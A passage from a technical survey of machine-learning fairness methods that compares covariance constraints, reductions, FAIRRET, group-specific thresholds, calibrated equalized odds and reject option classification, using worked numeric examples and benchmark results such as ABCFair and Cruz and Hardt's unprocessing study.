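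Mutual information also gives less weight to gaps that affect small groups, for the reason given above. Holistic AI's software documentation page *Prejudice Remover Regularizer* describes a normalised index that divides mutual information by √(H(Y)H(S)), where S is the protected attribute. In the example with the single digit, normalising brings the two cases much closer, to 0.16 for the small minority and 0.19 for equal groups.

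Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, use covariance instead. A linear classifier accepts people on one side of a boundary, and d is a person's distance from it, positive on the accepting side. Let z be 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, with average z̄. The constraint keeps

(1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) dᵢ

close to zero, where N is the number of people. Zafar and colleagues intended this as a substitute for the 80% rule, so the target is a loose form of demographic parity. They also offer a reversed version that minimises the covariance subject to a limit on lost accuracy. It reflects the "business necessity" defence in American discrimination law, under which an employer may justify some disparity in order to meet performance needs.

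*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016), a companion paper by the same researchers, derives different definitions of fairness from almost the same formula. It replaces d with a quantity that is zero for everyone the classifier gets right. The constraint then targets equal overall error rates, equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates, depending on whose errors remain in the sum. The researchers recommend these definitions only where the true labels are reliable. They suggest equal false positive rates for pretrial detention, where the worse error is to jail an innocent person, and equal false negative rates for loans.

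Methods that share a definition of fairness can still differ in whether they let decisions depend directly on a person's group. Zafar and colleagues use the protected attribute only during training, because they also want to avoid "disparate treatment", the legal term for basing decisions on it. Zhang and colleagues let the classifier use the attribute when making decisions. In their simulation, a model trained without debiasing gave the protected attribute a weight of about 0.7. Debiasing for demographic parity changed the weight to about −0.6, which cancelled what the other feature revealed about the group.

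### Methods with a selectable notion

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) built a method that lets the user specify the definition of fairness as a list of constraints. Each constraint compares the classifier's average decisions across specified sets of people. Demographic parity requires the average decision in each group to equal the overall average. Equalized odds requires the average among members of a group with a given label to equal the average among everyone with that label. The user also sets how large a violation to allow.

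The method gives each constraint a weight and raises the weight when the classifier violates the constraint. It then converts the weights into penalties for individual decisions and trains an ordinary classifier to minimise the total penalty. Suppose the classifier selects too many people from group A, and the current weights add 0.1 to the penalty for accepting anyone from A and subtract 0.1 for anyone from B. If a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1, the classifier minimises the expected penalty by accepting people from A only when their probability of being qualified exceeds 55%, and people from B when it exceeds 45%. It can apply these separate thresholds only if the features reveal the group. The process repeats until adjusting either the weights or the classifier brings little improvement. Defrance and colleagues note that the underlying learning algorithm does not need any information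 about the fairness notion.

Agarwal and colleagues add that their method can reproduce reweighing's weights, but only with the equalized odds constraints. The demographic parity constraints change the loss for accepting someone by the same amount for everyone in a group, whereas reweighing treats qualified and unqualified members differently. This lends some support to the CDEI's doubts about which notion of fairness reweighing promotes.

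The framework excludes calibration and predictive parity. Each average must cover a set of people fixed in advance, but predictive parity concerns the people accepted, who change with the classifier. The guarantee applies to a randomised classifier, which picks one of several trained classifiers at random for each decision. Selection rates are then equal on average, within the tolerance and a sampling error that is larger for small groups, but two identical applicants may receive different answers. As an alternative, Agarwal and colleagues propose searching for a single classifier, which may be less accurate or modestly violate the constraints.

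Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, provide a penalty for neural networks that covers more notions. The user chooses a statistic, and the penalty measures how far each group's value is from the overall value. The statistic has the form

E[S(α₀ + fβ₀)] / E[S(α₁ + fβ₁)]

where E is an average over all people, S marks membership of the group and f is the decision. The four terms α₀, β₀, α₁ and β₁ may depend on the features and the true label, and choosing them chooses the notion. Buyl and colleagues list eight notions of this form, including these four:

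| Notion | Numerator (members of the group) | Denominator (members of the group) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Accepted | All |
| Equal opportunity | Qualified and accepted | Qualified |
| Predictive parity | Qualified and accepted | Accepted |
| Treatment equality | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly accepted |

In tests on four datasets, the penalties worked well for demographic parity and equal opportunity, whose denominators do not depend on the classifier. For the other two definitions, one version of the penalty reduced violations modestly, while another usually increased violations and made predictions worse. A user who selects predictive parity can therefore get a model that is further from it than one trained without the penalty.

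The penalty also contains choices besides the notion of fairness. The penalty measures each gap relative to the overall rate, so a difference of five percentage points counts for more when few people are accepted. One version adds up the violations across groups, while another focuses on the worst one. When there are several protected attributes, the penalty covers each separately but not their combinations.

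### Surrogates and how they fail

Most of these methods train the model with a surrogate for the chosen fairness notion, a smooth quantity that is meant to rise and fall with the real one. They need a surrogate because a selection rate counts decisions, and a small change in the weights usually changes no decisions. The rate stays flat until someone crosses the threshold and then jumps, so it has no slope that training can use.

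Buyl and colleagues, for example, average the scores instead of the decisions. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.45, while half of group B scores 0.9 and the other half scores zero. Both groups average 0.45, so the penalty for violating demographic parity is zero. If the system accepted each person with a probability equal to their score, it would accept 45% of each group. But with a threshold of 0.5, it would accept nobody from A and half of B. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that statistics computed from scores only approximate the fairness notions, which concern decisions.

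The covariance constraint has a similar weakness. With two groups of equal size, covariance is a quarter of the difference between their average distances from the boundary. Suppose half of group A is at +1 and half at −1, while 10% of group B is at +9 and 90% at −1. Both averages are zero, so the constraint is satisfied, yet the classifier accepts 50% of A and 10% of B, a ratio far below what the 80% rule requires. Groups with equal selection rates can also violate the constraint, because their average distances may differ.

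Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, examined this problem in several published methods. They proved that covariance and a closely related constraint ignore the classifier's intercept, the constant that shifts the decision boundary so that more or fewer people are accepted. In the example above, moving everyone's distance down by 2 leaves the covariance at zero but changes the gap in acceptance rates from 40 points to 10, because the classifier now accepts nobody from A and 10% of B.

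The problem is worse with flexible models. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people from the census data, varying the strictness of the fairness constraint and a separate limit on the model's complexity. For complex models, a stricter constraint had no effect on the actual gap in selection rates, which in effect depended on the complexity setting instead. Such a model can satisfy the constraint by moving a few people very far from the boundary, which shifts the group's average but hardly changes its selection rate.

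They also tested a method whose guarantee relies on an upper and a lower bound on the gap. On their illustrative dataset, no classifier could satisfy the constraints unless the tolerance exceeded 1.13. Since a gap in selection rates cannot exceed 1, a tolerance that large permits any classifier.

SearchFair, the method Lohaus and colleagues propose, uses a surrogate to steer training but measures the actual gap to decide when to stop. It trains the model repeatedly with different penalty strengths. If a weak penalty leaves one group ahead and a strong one puts the other ahead, some strength in between should give a gap of zero. They prove this under technical conditions that ensure the gap changes smoothly with the strength. On six datasets, SearchFair reliably brought the gap close to zero, and only one earlier method matched it. But on the census data, every method that achieved demographic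 parity did so by giving nearly everyone the same prediction.

More recent work tries to make the surrogate accurate. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, replace each decision with a steep S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so moving one person very far from the boundary barely changes the group's average. If every value on the curve is within γ of 0 or 1, and the surrogate gap is at most ε, the actual gap is at most about ε + γ. With ε at 0.02 and γ at 0.05, for example, the selection rates can differ by at most about seven percentage points. Covariance has no comparable limit, because distances from the boundary are unbounded.

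Khatti and colleagues also impose the surrogate as a strict constraint rather than a penalty. They set various minimum ratios between the groups' selection rates, using census data and law school records. The ratios achieved fell well short of these minimums with an ordinary S-shaped curve but matched them closely with curves 50 times steeper. When they used penalties on the law school data instead, a stronger penalty did not always produce a fairer model.

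This largely solves the problem of a model satisfying a constraint while violating the fairness notion that the constraint represents, at least for notions based on selection rates. Khatti and colleagues say their approach extends to other notions, but they concentrated on this kind. The value of γ is also known only after training, when a developer could simply measure the actual gap. A more accurate surrogate for demographic parity doesn't help a developer who needed equalized odds.

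### Fixed and selectable notions

Some of these methods have a fixed definition of fairness, but others take the definition as a separate setting, so their names do not identify which definition was used.

| Method | Is the notion fixed? | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | Yes: demographic parity | Mutual information between prediction and group |
| Covariance with distance from the boundary | Yes: a loose form of demographic parity | Average distances in each group |
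| Covariance among misclassified people | No: equal overall error, false positive or false negative rates | Whose errors enter the sum |
| Adversarial debiasing | No: demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity | What the adversary receives and which cases it trains on |
| LAFTR | No: the same three | The adversary's objective and inputs |
| Reductions | No: many notions, but not calibration or predictive parity | The list of constraints |
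| FAIRRET | No: eight listed notions, some hard to achieve | The statistic to equalise |

An implementation of adversarial debiasing can fix the notion of fairness that the method itself leaves the developer to choose. Buyl and colleagues observe that the adversarial methods in popular toolkits support only a limited range of notions, and the one in their own comparison targeted only independence between output and group. A reader told that a developer used "adversarial debiasing" therefore needs to know which implementation it was and which inputs the adversary received.

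## Methods that change decisions after training

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still set a separate decision threshold for each group, using only a set of past cases with their scores, true labels and groups. The definition of fairness depends on which rates the thresholds equalise.

### Group-specific thresholds

Suppose a model gives each of the 200 applicants one of five scores. The scores are calibrated, so in each group, 90% of applicants who score 0.9 are qualified, and likewise for the other scores.

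| Score | People in A | Qualified in A | People in B | Qualified in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 27 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 60 | 6 |

The next table applies four rules to these scores, with group A's figure before group B's.

| Rule | Lowest accepted score | Accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate | Qualified among accepted |
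|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 0.7 / 0.7 | 60 / 20 | 80% / 53% | 30% / 6% | 80% / 80% |
| Demographic parity | 0.9 / 0.5 | 30 / 30 | 45% / 70% | 8% / 13% | 90% / 70% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.7 / 0.3 | 60 / 40 | 80% / 80% | 30% / 23% | 80% / 60% |
| Equalized odds | 0.7 / 0.3, plus a lottery in B | 60 / 45 | 80% / 80% | 30% / 30% | 80% / 53% |

The single cut-off happens to satisfy predictive parity, but it selects 80% of the qualified people in A and only 53% in B. Under demographic parity, A's cut-off rises and B's falls until each group has 30 places. Under equal opportunity, A's cut-off stays at 0.7 and B's falls to 0.3. An applicant from B with a score of 0.3 therefore gets a place under equal opportunity but not under demographic parity. With finer scores, many pairs of cut-offs would satisfy each definition, and Hardt and colleagues choose the pair that minimizes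 the decision-maker's loss from errors.

Equalized odds needs a lottery because it equalises two rates at once. Each cut-off produces a false positive rate and a true positive rate, and plotting these pairs for every cut-off gives a group's ROC curve. Equal opportunity requires only that the two groups have the same true positive rate, which is always possible if the scores are fine enough. Equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate, so both groups must be at a point where their curves meet. The curves may never cross, or may cross only where the trade-off between errors is poor.

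In the example, A's cut-off of 0.7 gives a false positive rate of 30% and a true positive rate of 80%. B's cut-off of 0.3 gives the same true positive rate but a false positive rate of only 23%, so the rule has to make worse decisions about B. It can ignore the scores of one in eight members of B, picked at random, and accept each of them with a probability of 80%:

True positive rate in B: 7/8 × 80% + 1/8 × 80% = 80%

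False positive rate in B: 7/8 × 22.9% + 1/8 × 80% = 30%

An applicant from B with a score of 0.9 now has a 2.5% chance of refusal, while one with a score of 0.1 has a 10% chance of acceptance. On average, five more unqualified people from B are accepted, and the number of qualified people accepted from B doesn't change. Fairlearn's developers warn that such lotteries amount to "leveling down", making predictions worse for the better-off group without helping the other. In their own example, a model predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital, and a rule enforces equalized odds by race. The rule ignores the scores of about 45% of Asian patients, against 7% of white patients, and gives every patient whose score it ignores a 51% chance of a positive prediction.

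Hardt and colleagues compared the costs of these notions on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They assumed a lender who profits only from lending to people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. The most profitable rule sets a separate threshold for each race at the score where that chance is 82%. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of that profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit because the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the group whose scores were least informative. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage because the lender bears the cost of poor prediction and can reduce it by collecting better data. Their argument depends on the lender being able to afford to improve the model and on recorded defaults being a reliable label.

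### Packages that offer a choice of notion

Lotteries are often necessary because the groups' error rates must be exactly equal. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, introduced error-parity, a software package that allows a gap up to a set tolerance. It treats each group's false positive and true positive rates as variables and uses linear programming to find the combination with the lowest loss within the tolerance. In one illustration, a tolerance of 0.05 removed the need to randomise. In the example of 200 applicants, a tolerance of 0.08 would permit the equal opportunity cut-offs without a lottery, because the false positive rates differ by about seven percentage points. Cruz and Hardt also found that thresholds on an accurate model matched or outperformed every pre-processing and in-processing method they tested.

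The error-parity package can enforce equalized odds, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates or demographic parity. Its documentation page, *Constraints*, recommends equalized odds where both types of error matter and base rates differ, and equal opportunity where the priority is to avoid missing true positives. Its advice to use demographic parity where groups should receive positive decisions at similar rates only restates the definition.

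*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is a package that leaves more of the definition to the user. It sorts each group's cases by score and keeps a running count of positive and negative labels, which gives the numbers of true and false positives and negatives at any threshold. It then tries combinations of thresholds across groups. The user supplies an objective and a constraint, and either can be any measure based on those four numbers. Users can therefore choose predictive parity, which the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues does not allow. They can also set a minimum for every group instead of requiring equality. In the example, a single cut-off of 0.5 would find 88% of the qualified people in A and 70% in B, which meets a 70% minimum but satisfies neither equal opportunity nor demographic parity. If no thresholds satisfy the constraint, the package returns those that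 come closest, so users still need to check the result.

OxonFair chooses thresholds on data the model did not see in training. This matters for models that fit their training data perfectly, because they make no training errors for a fairness method to balance. Delaney and colleagues trained one such decision tree on census data using Fairlearn's version of reductions. The gap in true positive rates was zero on the training data but 8.8 percentage points on new data. With OxonFair, the gap on new data was 1.1 points.

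### Calibrated equalized odds

Under Hardt and colleagues' thresholds, accepted people can be more likely to be qualified in one group than in another. With the equal opportunity cut-offs, 80% of the people accepted from A are qualified, but only 60% of those from B. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, looked for a way to keep scores calibrated in every group while making error rates more equal across groups. They measured errors on the scores themselves, defining the false positive rate as the average score of people whose true label is negative, and the false negative rate as the average of 1 minus the score among people whose true label is positive.

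Because of the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved, the method cannot equalise both rates, so it equalises a single cost,

a × false positive rate + b × false negative rate

where the developer chooses the weights a and b. Setting b to zero, for instance, equalises only the false positive rates.

The method randomly picks some members of the group with the lower cost and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, which raises that group's cost. The scores remain calibrated because about 30% of a random sample from group B are qualified, which matches a score of 0.3.

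In the example, the false positive rate measured this way is 0.415 in A and 0.186 in B, and the false negative rate is 0.277 in A and 0.433 in B. The method cannot equalise either rate between A and B. Giving everyone in B a score of 0.3 would raise B's false positive rate only to 0.3, and giving everyone in A a score of 0.6 would raise A's false negative rate only to 0.4.

The method can equalise the sum of the two rates, which is 0.69 in A and 0.62 in B, by replacing the scores of about 19% of group B. But this widens the gap in false negative rates from 16 points to 21. Some people in B who scored 0.9 randomly receive 0.3 instead, and nobody in A benefits.

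Pleiss and colleagues proved that, given the best available calibrated scores, no method that meets both conditions can do better than this lottery. They consider the result unsatisfactory, especially in health care and criminal justice, and suggest that choosing either calibration or equal error rates may be better. AIF360 calls the method "calibrated equalized odds". Users can equalise false positive rates, false negative rates or, by default, a weighted combination of the two. The name could lead a reader to expect both error rates to be equal.

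### Reject option classification

Reject option classification changes only uncertain decisions. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, assume that a biased decision-maker first judges a person's merit and then adds or subtracts a little depending on the person's group. This bias changes the outcome only for people near the decision boundary. The method therefore treats any score within a distance η of 0.5 as unreliable. Within that band, it accepts everyone from the disadvantaged group and rejects everyone from the favoured group.

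This is equivalent to setting a threshold of 0.5 − η for one group and 0.5 + η for the other. In the example, a margin of 0.1 covers only people who score 0.5, so the method accepts 60 people from A and 30 from B. A margin of 0.2 covers scores from 0.3 to 0.7, and the method accepts 30 from A and 40 from B, which reverses the gap. The version in AIF360 can also move the centre of the band. A band from 0.5 to 0.7 would accept 30 from each group, as the demographic parity cut-offs do.

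A fairness metric, rather than the idea that bias affects borderline cases, determines how wide the band should be. By default, AIF360 looks for a band that keeps the difference in selection rates within five percentage points, but users can instead choose a metric based on true positive rates or on both error rates. Developers who justify the method in the same way may therefore be pursuing different notions of fairness.

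Kamiran and colleagues also propose measuring discrimination as the gap in selection rates minus the part that a legitimate factor explains. Suppose a university's medical programme accepts 20% of applicants and its other programmes accept 60%, and each programme accepts men and women at the same rate. If 70% of women and 30% of men apply for medicine, the university accepts 32% of women and 48% of men. The choice of programme explains the entire 16-point gap, so the remaining discrimination is zero. Kamiran and colleagues leave experts in the field to decide which factors count as legitimate, and acknowledge that the selection is "often debatable".

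The Alan Turing Institute's *Reject Option Classification* notes that the method does not help people whom a biased model confidently rejects. If past discrimination has pushed a qualified person's score down to 0.1, a band around 0.5 will probably not include that score.

### Knowing each person's group

Most of these methods require a person's group membership at decision time, whereas pre-processing and in-processing methods often need it only during training. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) point out in *ABCFair* that collecting this information for every prediction raises privacy concerns and is often infeasible. Fairlearn's developers also caution that using separate thresholds for each group might count as disparate treatment under American law or direct discrimination under European law.

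OxonFair can use a second classifier to predict each person's group. Suppose the predictions are right for 90% of people in each group, and the errors are unrelated to scores or qualifications. About 82% of the qualified people in A and 77% in B would then pass the equal opportunity cut-offs, because some people would face the other group's cut-off. OxonFair compensates by choosing cut-offs for the predicted groups that reduce the gap between the actual groups. It still needs accurate group data for the cases used to set the cut-offs, and people whose group is predicted wrongly still face the other group's cut-off.

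### Which groups count

Every group notion of fairness, at any stage of intervention, requires a list of groups. Defrance and colleagues distinguish several ways to define them. A binary format compares one advantaged group with one disadvantaged group, while a categorical format allows any number of groups. When there are several attributes, such as sex and race, a parallel format considers them one at a time, and an intersectional format treats each combination, such as Black women, as a separate group.

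AIF360's versions of calibrated equalized odds and reject option classification both require exactly two groups. Combining groups to meet this requirement can hide differences between them. If a classifier accepts 40% of the majority, 60% of one minority and 20% of another equally large minority, the two minorities together have an acceptance rate of 40%, so comparing them with the majority shows perfect demographic parity.

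Reporting results separately by sex and by race can hide the total exclusion of a subgroup. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population divided equally by sex and by race. The table shows a version with 200 people and a classifier that accepts every Black man, every white woman and no one else.

| | Men | Women | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
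| Black | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% | |

A classifier can accept 50% of each sex and each race while rejecting every Black woman and every white man. If qualifications are spread evenly across the four subgroups, it also satisfies equal opportunity for sex and race separately. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme disparities among subgroups when they applied standard methods to real data.

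Requiring parity for every conceivable subgroup is impossible, because the people whom an imperfect classifier gets wrong are themselves a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues therefore propose choosing a large but structured collection of subgroups, such as all combinations of the protected attributes. For demographic parity, each subgroup must satisfy

(subgroup's share of the population) × |overall acceptance rate − subgroup's acceptance rate| ≤ γ

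where γ is the tolerance. For Black women in the table, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. The first factor makes the condition more lenient for small subgroups, whose rates are harder to estimate. But if the overall acceptance rate is 50% and γ is 0.01, a classifier could reject every member of a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population.

Checking the condition is also difficult, since 18 yes-or-no attributes have 262,144 full combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst violation is as hard as a learning problem that probably has no efficient general solution. In practice, they used ordinary regression to search for violations. Their training method alternates between an auditor, which looks for the subgroup with the worst violation, and a learner, which adjusts the classifier in response. On crime data with 18 protected attributes, the method brought false positive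 rates close together across a very large collection of subgroups while keeping the classifier useful.

### Scores or decisions

Parity can apply to a model's yes-or-no decisions (hard outputs) or to its scores (soft outputs). The demographic parity cut-offs in the example accept 30 people from each group, so parity holds for the decisions. But the average score is still 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B, because group thresholds leave the scores unchanged. If the system passes the scores to a caseworker who deals with the highest first, far more people from A will be at the top of the list.

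Equal average scores across groups do not ensure parity in decisions either, as the problems with surrogates during training showed. If scores are independent of group, decisions made at any common threshold satisfy parity. Hardt and colleagues make the corresponding point about equalized odds, which holds for the decisions if it holds for the whole distribution of scores.

Defrance and colleagues argue that the right choice between soft outputs (scores) and hard outputs (decisions) depends on how people will use them. Scores matter more when a human makes the final decision, which is common where the stakes are high. Among the ten methods they compare, the prejudice remover, LAFTR and FAIRRET optimise soft outputs, while reductions and error-parity optimise hard ones. Two methods for demographic parity can therefore be designed to equalise different quantities.

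### How large a gap to allow, and how to measure it

A tolerance is hard to interpret without the formula for the gap. Selection rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point, as do rates of 51% and 50%, but the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.5 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. Both cases fall within AIF360's default limit of five percentage points for reject option classification, but the first fails the 80% rule.

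The two kinds of limit agree only at particular selection rates. When the higher rate is 25%, a five-point limit and the 80% rule both allow the lower rate to fall to 20%. Below that, the five-point limit is more lenient, and above it, stricter. For example, rates of 70% and 60% break the five-point limit but satisfy the 80% rule, with a ratio of 0.86.

A ratio also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. If two groups have selection rates of 2% and 1%, their rejection rates are 98% and 99%. The difference is one percentage point for either outcome, but the ratio is 0.5 for selection and about 0.99 for rejection, so the same decisions look very unequal by the first ratio and nearly equal by the second.

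Defrance and colleagues use a third measure, which divides each group's rate by the overall rate and reports the largest departure from 1. For rates of 2% and 1%, the result is 33% if the groups are the same size. If the group with the 1% rate makes up a tenth of the population, the overall rate is 1.9% and the result is 47%. If the group with the 2% rate makes up a tenth instead, the result is 82%. The size of the violation depends on the groups' relative sizes as well as on how the system treats each group.

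Equalized odds involves two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates, so users must also choose how the tolerance applies to them. According to *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer*, error-parity applies the tolerance to the larger gap by default, but users can choose another way of combining the two. If each gap is four percentage points, a tolerance of 0.05 allows the result when it applies to the larger gap but not when it applies to their sum.

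By default, error-parity and Fairlearn's threshold method both enforce exact parity. Since version 0.13, Fairlearn has offered a tolerance for most fairness notions, but not for equalized odds, the notion most likely to require a lottery.

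## Benchmark experiments on what each method achieves

Tests on real data confirm that a mitigation method can make a system fairer by one metric and less fair by another. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured eight methods with three metrics on census, COMPAS and credit data. The table gives some of their results for the census task, which is to predict who earns more than $50,000. The gaps are between men and women, in percentage points, and each figure averages four kinds of classifier and three random splits of the data.

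| Method | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates | Average of true and false positive gaps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 18.1 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 84.9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 4.8 | 21.8 | 11.7 | 84.1% |
| Reject option classification | 3.6 | 15.7 | 11.8 | 77.6% |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 10.5 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 82.6% |

All eight methods narrowed the gap in selection rates, but three widened the gap in true positive rates. Reject option classification and adversarial debiasing ranked first and second on demographic parity but last on equal opportunity, behind the model with no mitigation.

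Li and colleagues describe their version of adversarial debiasing as reducing the dependence between predictions and the protected attribute, which amounts to demographic parity. Because fewer women than men in the data are high earners, similar selection rates tend to give women the higher true positive rate, as in the earlier example with 45 places for each group. But the metrics are absolute values, so they do not show which sex had the higher true positive rate.

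The same method can behave differently on other data. On the COMPAS data, with sex as the protected attribute, reject option classification cut the gap in selection rates from 28.4 points to 5.7 and the gap in true positive rates from 22.1 to 4.2. Adversarial debiasing widened both gaps, to 34.8 and 26.9, so it did not achieve even the notion of fairness it was designed for.

*FairRF* (2026) also found that the best method changes with the metric. Reweighing with logistic regression did best on accuracy and demographic parity together. Equalized odds post-processing with random forests did best when the fairness metric was the average gap in error rates, and no method was clearly best for equal opportunity.

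### The ABCFair benchmark

Defrance and colleagues trace benchmarks of mitigation methods back to 2019, when one group simulated datasets with varying amounts of bias and another compared four methods on seven notions of fairness. In 2021, the Fairea benchmark added the minimum standard that a method should do better than flipping a model's decisions at random. Another study that year found that ordinary tuning could make models fairer without reducing their accuracy. The Fair Fairness Benchmark (FFB) later compared six in-processing methods.

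Defrance and colleagues object that such benchmarks tend to look for the best method on each dataset, even though the methods were solving different problems. Their own benchmark, ABCFair, tests ten methods on seven notions of fairness, three ways of defining groups, and both hard and soft outputs. Each notion equalises a single statistic, which excludes equalized odds. The next table lists what each method can enforce.

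| Method | Notions it can enforce | Output it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Data repairer | Demographic parity | Not applicable |
| Label flipping, prevalence sampling | None specified | Not applicable |
| Learned fair representations | Demographic parity | Scores |
| Prejudice remover | Demographic parity | Scores |
| LAFTR | Equalized odds, equal accuracy | Scores |
| FAIRRET (two versions) | All seven | Scores |
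| Reductions | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates, equal accuracy | Decisions |
| Error-parity | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates, equalized odds | Decisions |

The benchmark sets a limit on the fairness violation and reports the best performance each method achieves within it. One task is to predict who has public health insurance, using records of about 1.1 million Americans. Without mitigation, the model was 78.8% accurate. Error-parity matched that accuracy under a tight limit on violations of demographic parity between two groups. When the limit was 10% and covered sex, age and race in parallel, only error-parity and reductions met it, with accuracies of 77.5% and 49.6% respectively.

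The ranking changed when Defrance and colleagues evaluated scores instead of decisions. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive label scores higher than a randomly chosen person with a negative one, counting ties as half. One version of FAIRRET matched the unmitigated model's AUROC of 81.2% while satisfying the limits on soft demographic parity, but error-parity reached only about 69.5%.

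Error-parity lost this much even under the loosest limits, which allowed about as large a violation as the unmitigated model's, so the fairness constraint is probably not the main cause. A more likely cause is that error-parity produces yes-or-no decisions, which divide people into only two ranks. In group A of the earlier five-score example, the scores have an AUROC of 81%. Turning them into decisions with a cut-off of 0.7 lowers the AUROC to 75% without changing anyone's treatment, so the loss matters only if someone uses the ranking.

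The definition of the groups also had a large effect. When measured on scores, the unmitigated model's largest departure from the overall selection rate was about 5% with two groups, 17% with the attributes treated in parallel and 48% with intersectional groups. A developer could therefore call the same model nearly fair or very unfair under the same notion of fairness, depending on how the groups were defined. Pre-processing methods had particular difficulty reaching low fairness violations.

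### Success on a notion the method did not target

However, Defrance and colleagues report in ABCFair that LAFTR and the prejudice remover did well on equal opportunity, although neither can target it directly. They suggest that these methods may address bias at a "deeper" level.

The evidence is stronger for the prejudice remover. The benchmark lists LAFTR as able to target equalized odds, which includes equal opportunity. With two groups, there was also little to correct, because the unmitigated model's violation was only about 2%. With intersectional groups, it was 31%. When the violation was limited to less than that, the prejudice remover still had an AUROC of 79.2%, but LAFTR's fell to 74.6%.

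The example with five scores offers a simpler explanation than deeper bias. A single cut-off of 0.7 gives group B fewer selections and a lower true positive rate, so lowering B's cut-off to 0.5 narrows both gaps, from 40 people to 30 in selections and from 27 percentage points to 10 in true positive rates. But if the developer continues to full demographic parity, group B's true positive rate ends up 25 points higher than the other group's.

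A method built for demographic parity can therefore improve equal opportunity when applied mildly and worsen it when applied fully. This would explain both the ABCFair result and the census results of Li and colleagues, though neither study tested the explanation.

### Accuracy on biased and less biased labels

In benchmarks, fairer models are usually less accurate. But benchmarks measure accuracy against the recorded labels, which may be biased. In the earlier example of biased records, 45% of group B are truly qualified but the records show only 30%. With 100 people in each group, the records are wrong about 15 of the 200 people, so a classifier that judges everyone correctly scores 92.5%, while one that reproduces the records, including their errors, scores 100%.

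Defrance and colleagues tested this with a dataset of 856 students that has two sets of labels. One set records whether each student actually succeeded at school. The other contains guesses about this from people who saw some information about each student. Defrance and colleagues trained the models on the guesses and evaluated them against both sets, with sex and parents' education as the protected attributes.

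As the models became fairer, their accuracy fell when measured against the biased labels, which were guesses, but rose when measured against the real outcomes. The methods with the better trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the biased labels did worse on the real outcomes, so a developer with only the biased labels would have chosen the wrong method.

This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because the bias came from real human judgements. But it comes from one small dataset, and the school results may also be biased. Datasets with two sets of labels are rare, so nobody knows how often the order would reverse in other datasets.

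### Thresholds on the most accurate model

Cruz and Hardt asked whether any method achieves equalized odds while losing less accuracy than group-specific thresholds. They identified two flaws in earlier comparisons. Researchers usually required post-processing to meet the fairness definition exactly but let other methods leave a gap, which is an easier standard. The methods also started from different models, so one could look better simply because its model predicted better.

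Their remedy for the second flaw is "unprocessing". Suppose one model is 80% accurate with an equalized odds gap of 20 points, and another, trained with a fairness method, is 77% accurate with a gap of 5 points. Neither is better on both measures. Unprocessing keeps the second model's scores but sets each group's threshold to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. If accuracy rises only to 78%, the first model has the better scores. Adjusting the first model's thresholds to reduce its gap to 5 points should then leave it more than 77% accurate.

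Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models in each of 11 experiments on five large census datasets and one health survey. The models covered 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, including some with no fairness method. Each combination had 50 random choices of hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the step size of each update. In each experiment, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed every model, picked the most accurate one and computed its thresholds for a range of tolerances.

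In every experiment, that single model matched or beat all the others at every level of violation, within the margin of error. An earlier theorem by Hardt and colleagues makes this plausible, because it implies that thresholds are close to optimal when the scores are close to the best possible. Other researchers have constructed cases where thresholds do worse, but none appeared among the 11,000 models. The health survey, with about 49,000 people, had much wider margins of error than the census data.

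Fairness methods still produced the most accurate model on three of the five census datasets in the main experiments, which compared four racial groups. In each case, the method was either the correlation remover or a version of reductions. Cruz and Hardt infer that these methods had found more accurate scores, but note that some fairness methods use far more computing time, which may have given them an advantage over ordinary models.

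Their conclusion also assumes that equalized odds is the goal, since they did not compare the methods on demographic parity or predictive parity. Disparate treatment law may prevent the benchmark's best method from being used in practice, so *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) restricts its own method to one threshold for everyone.

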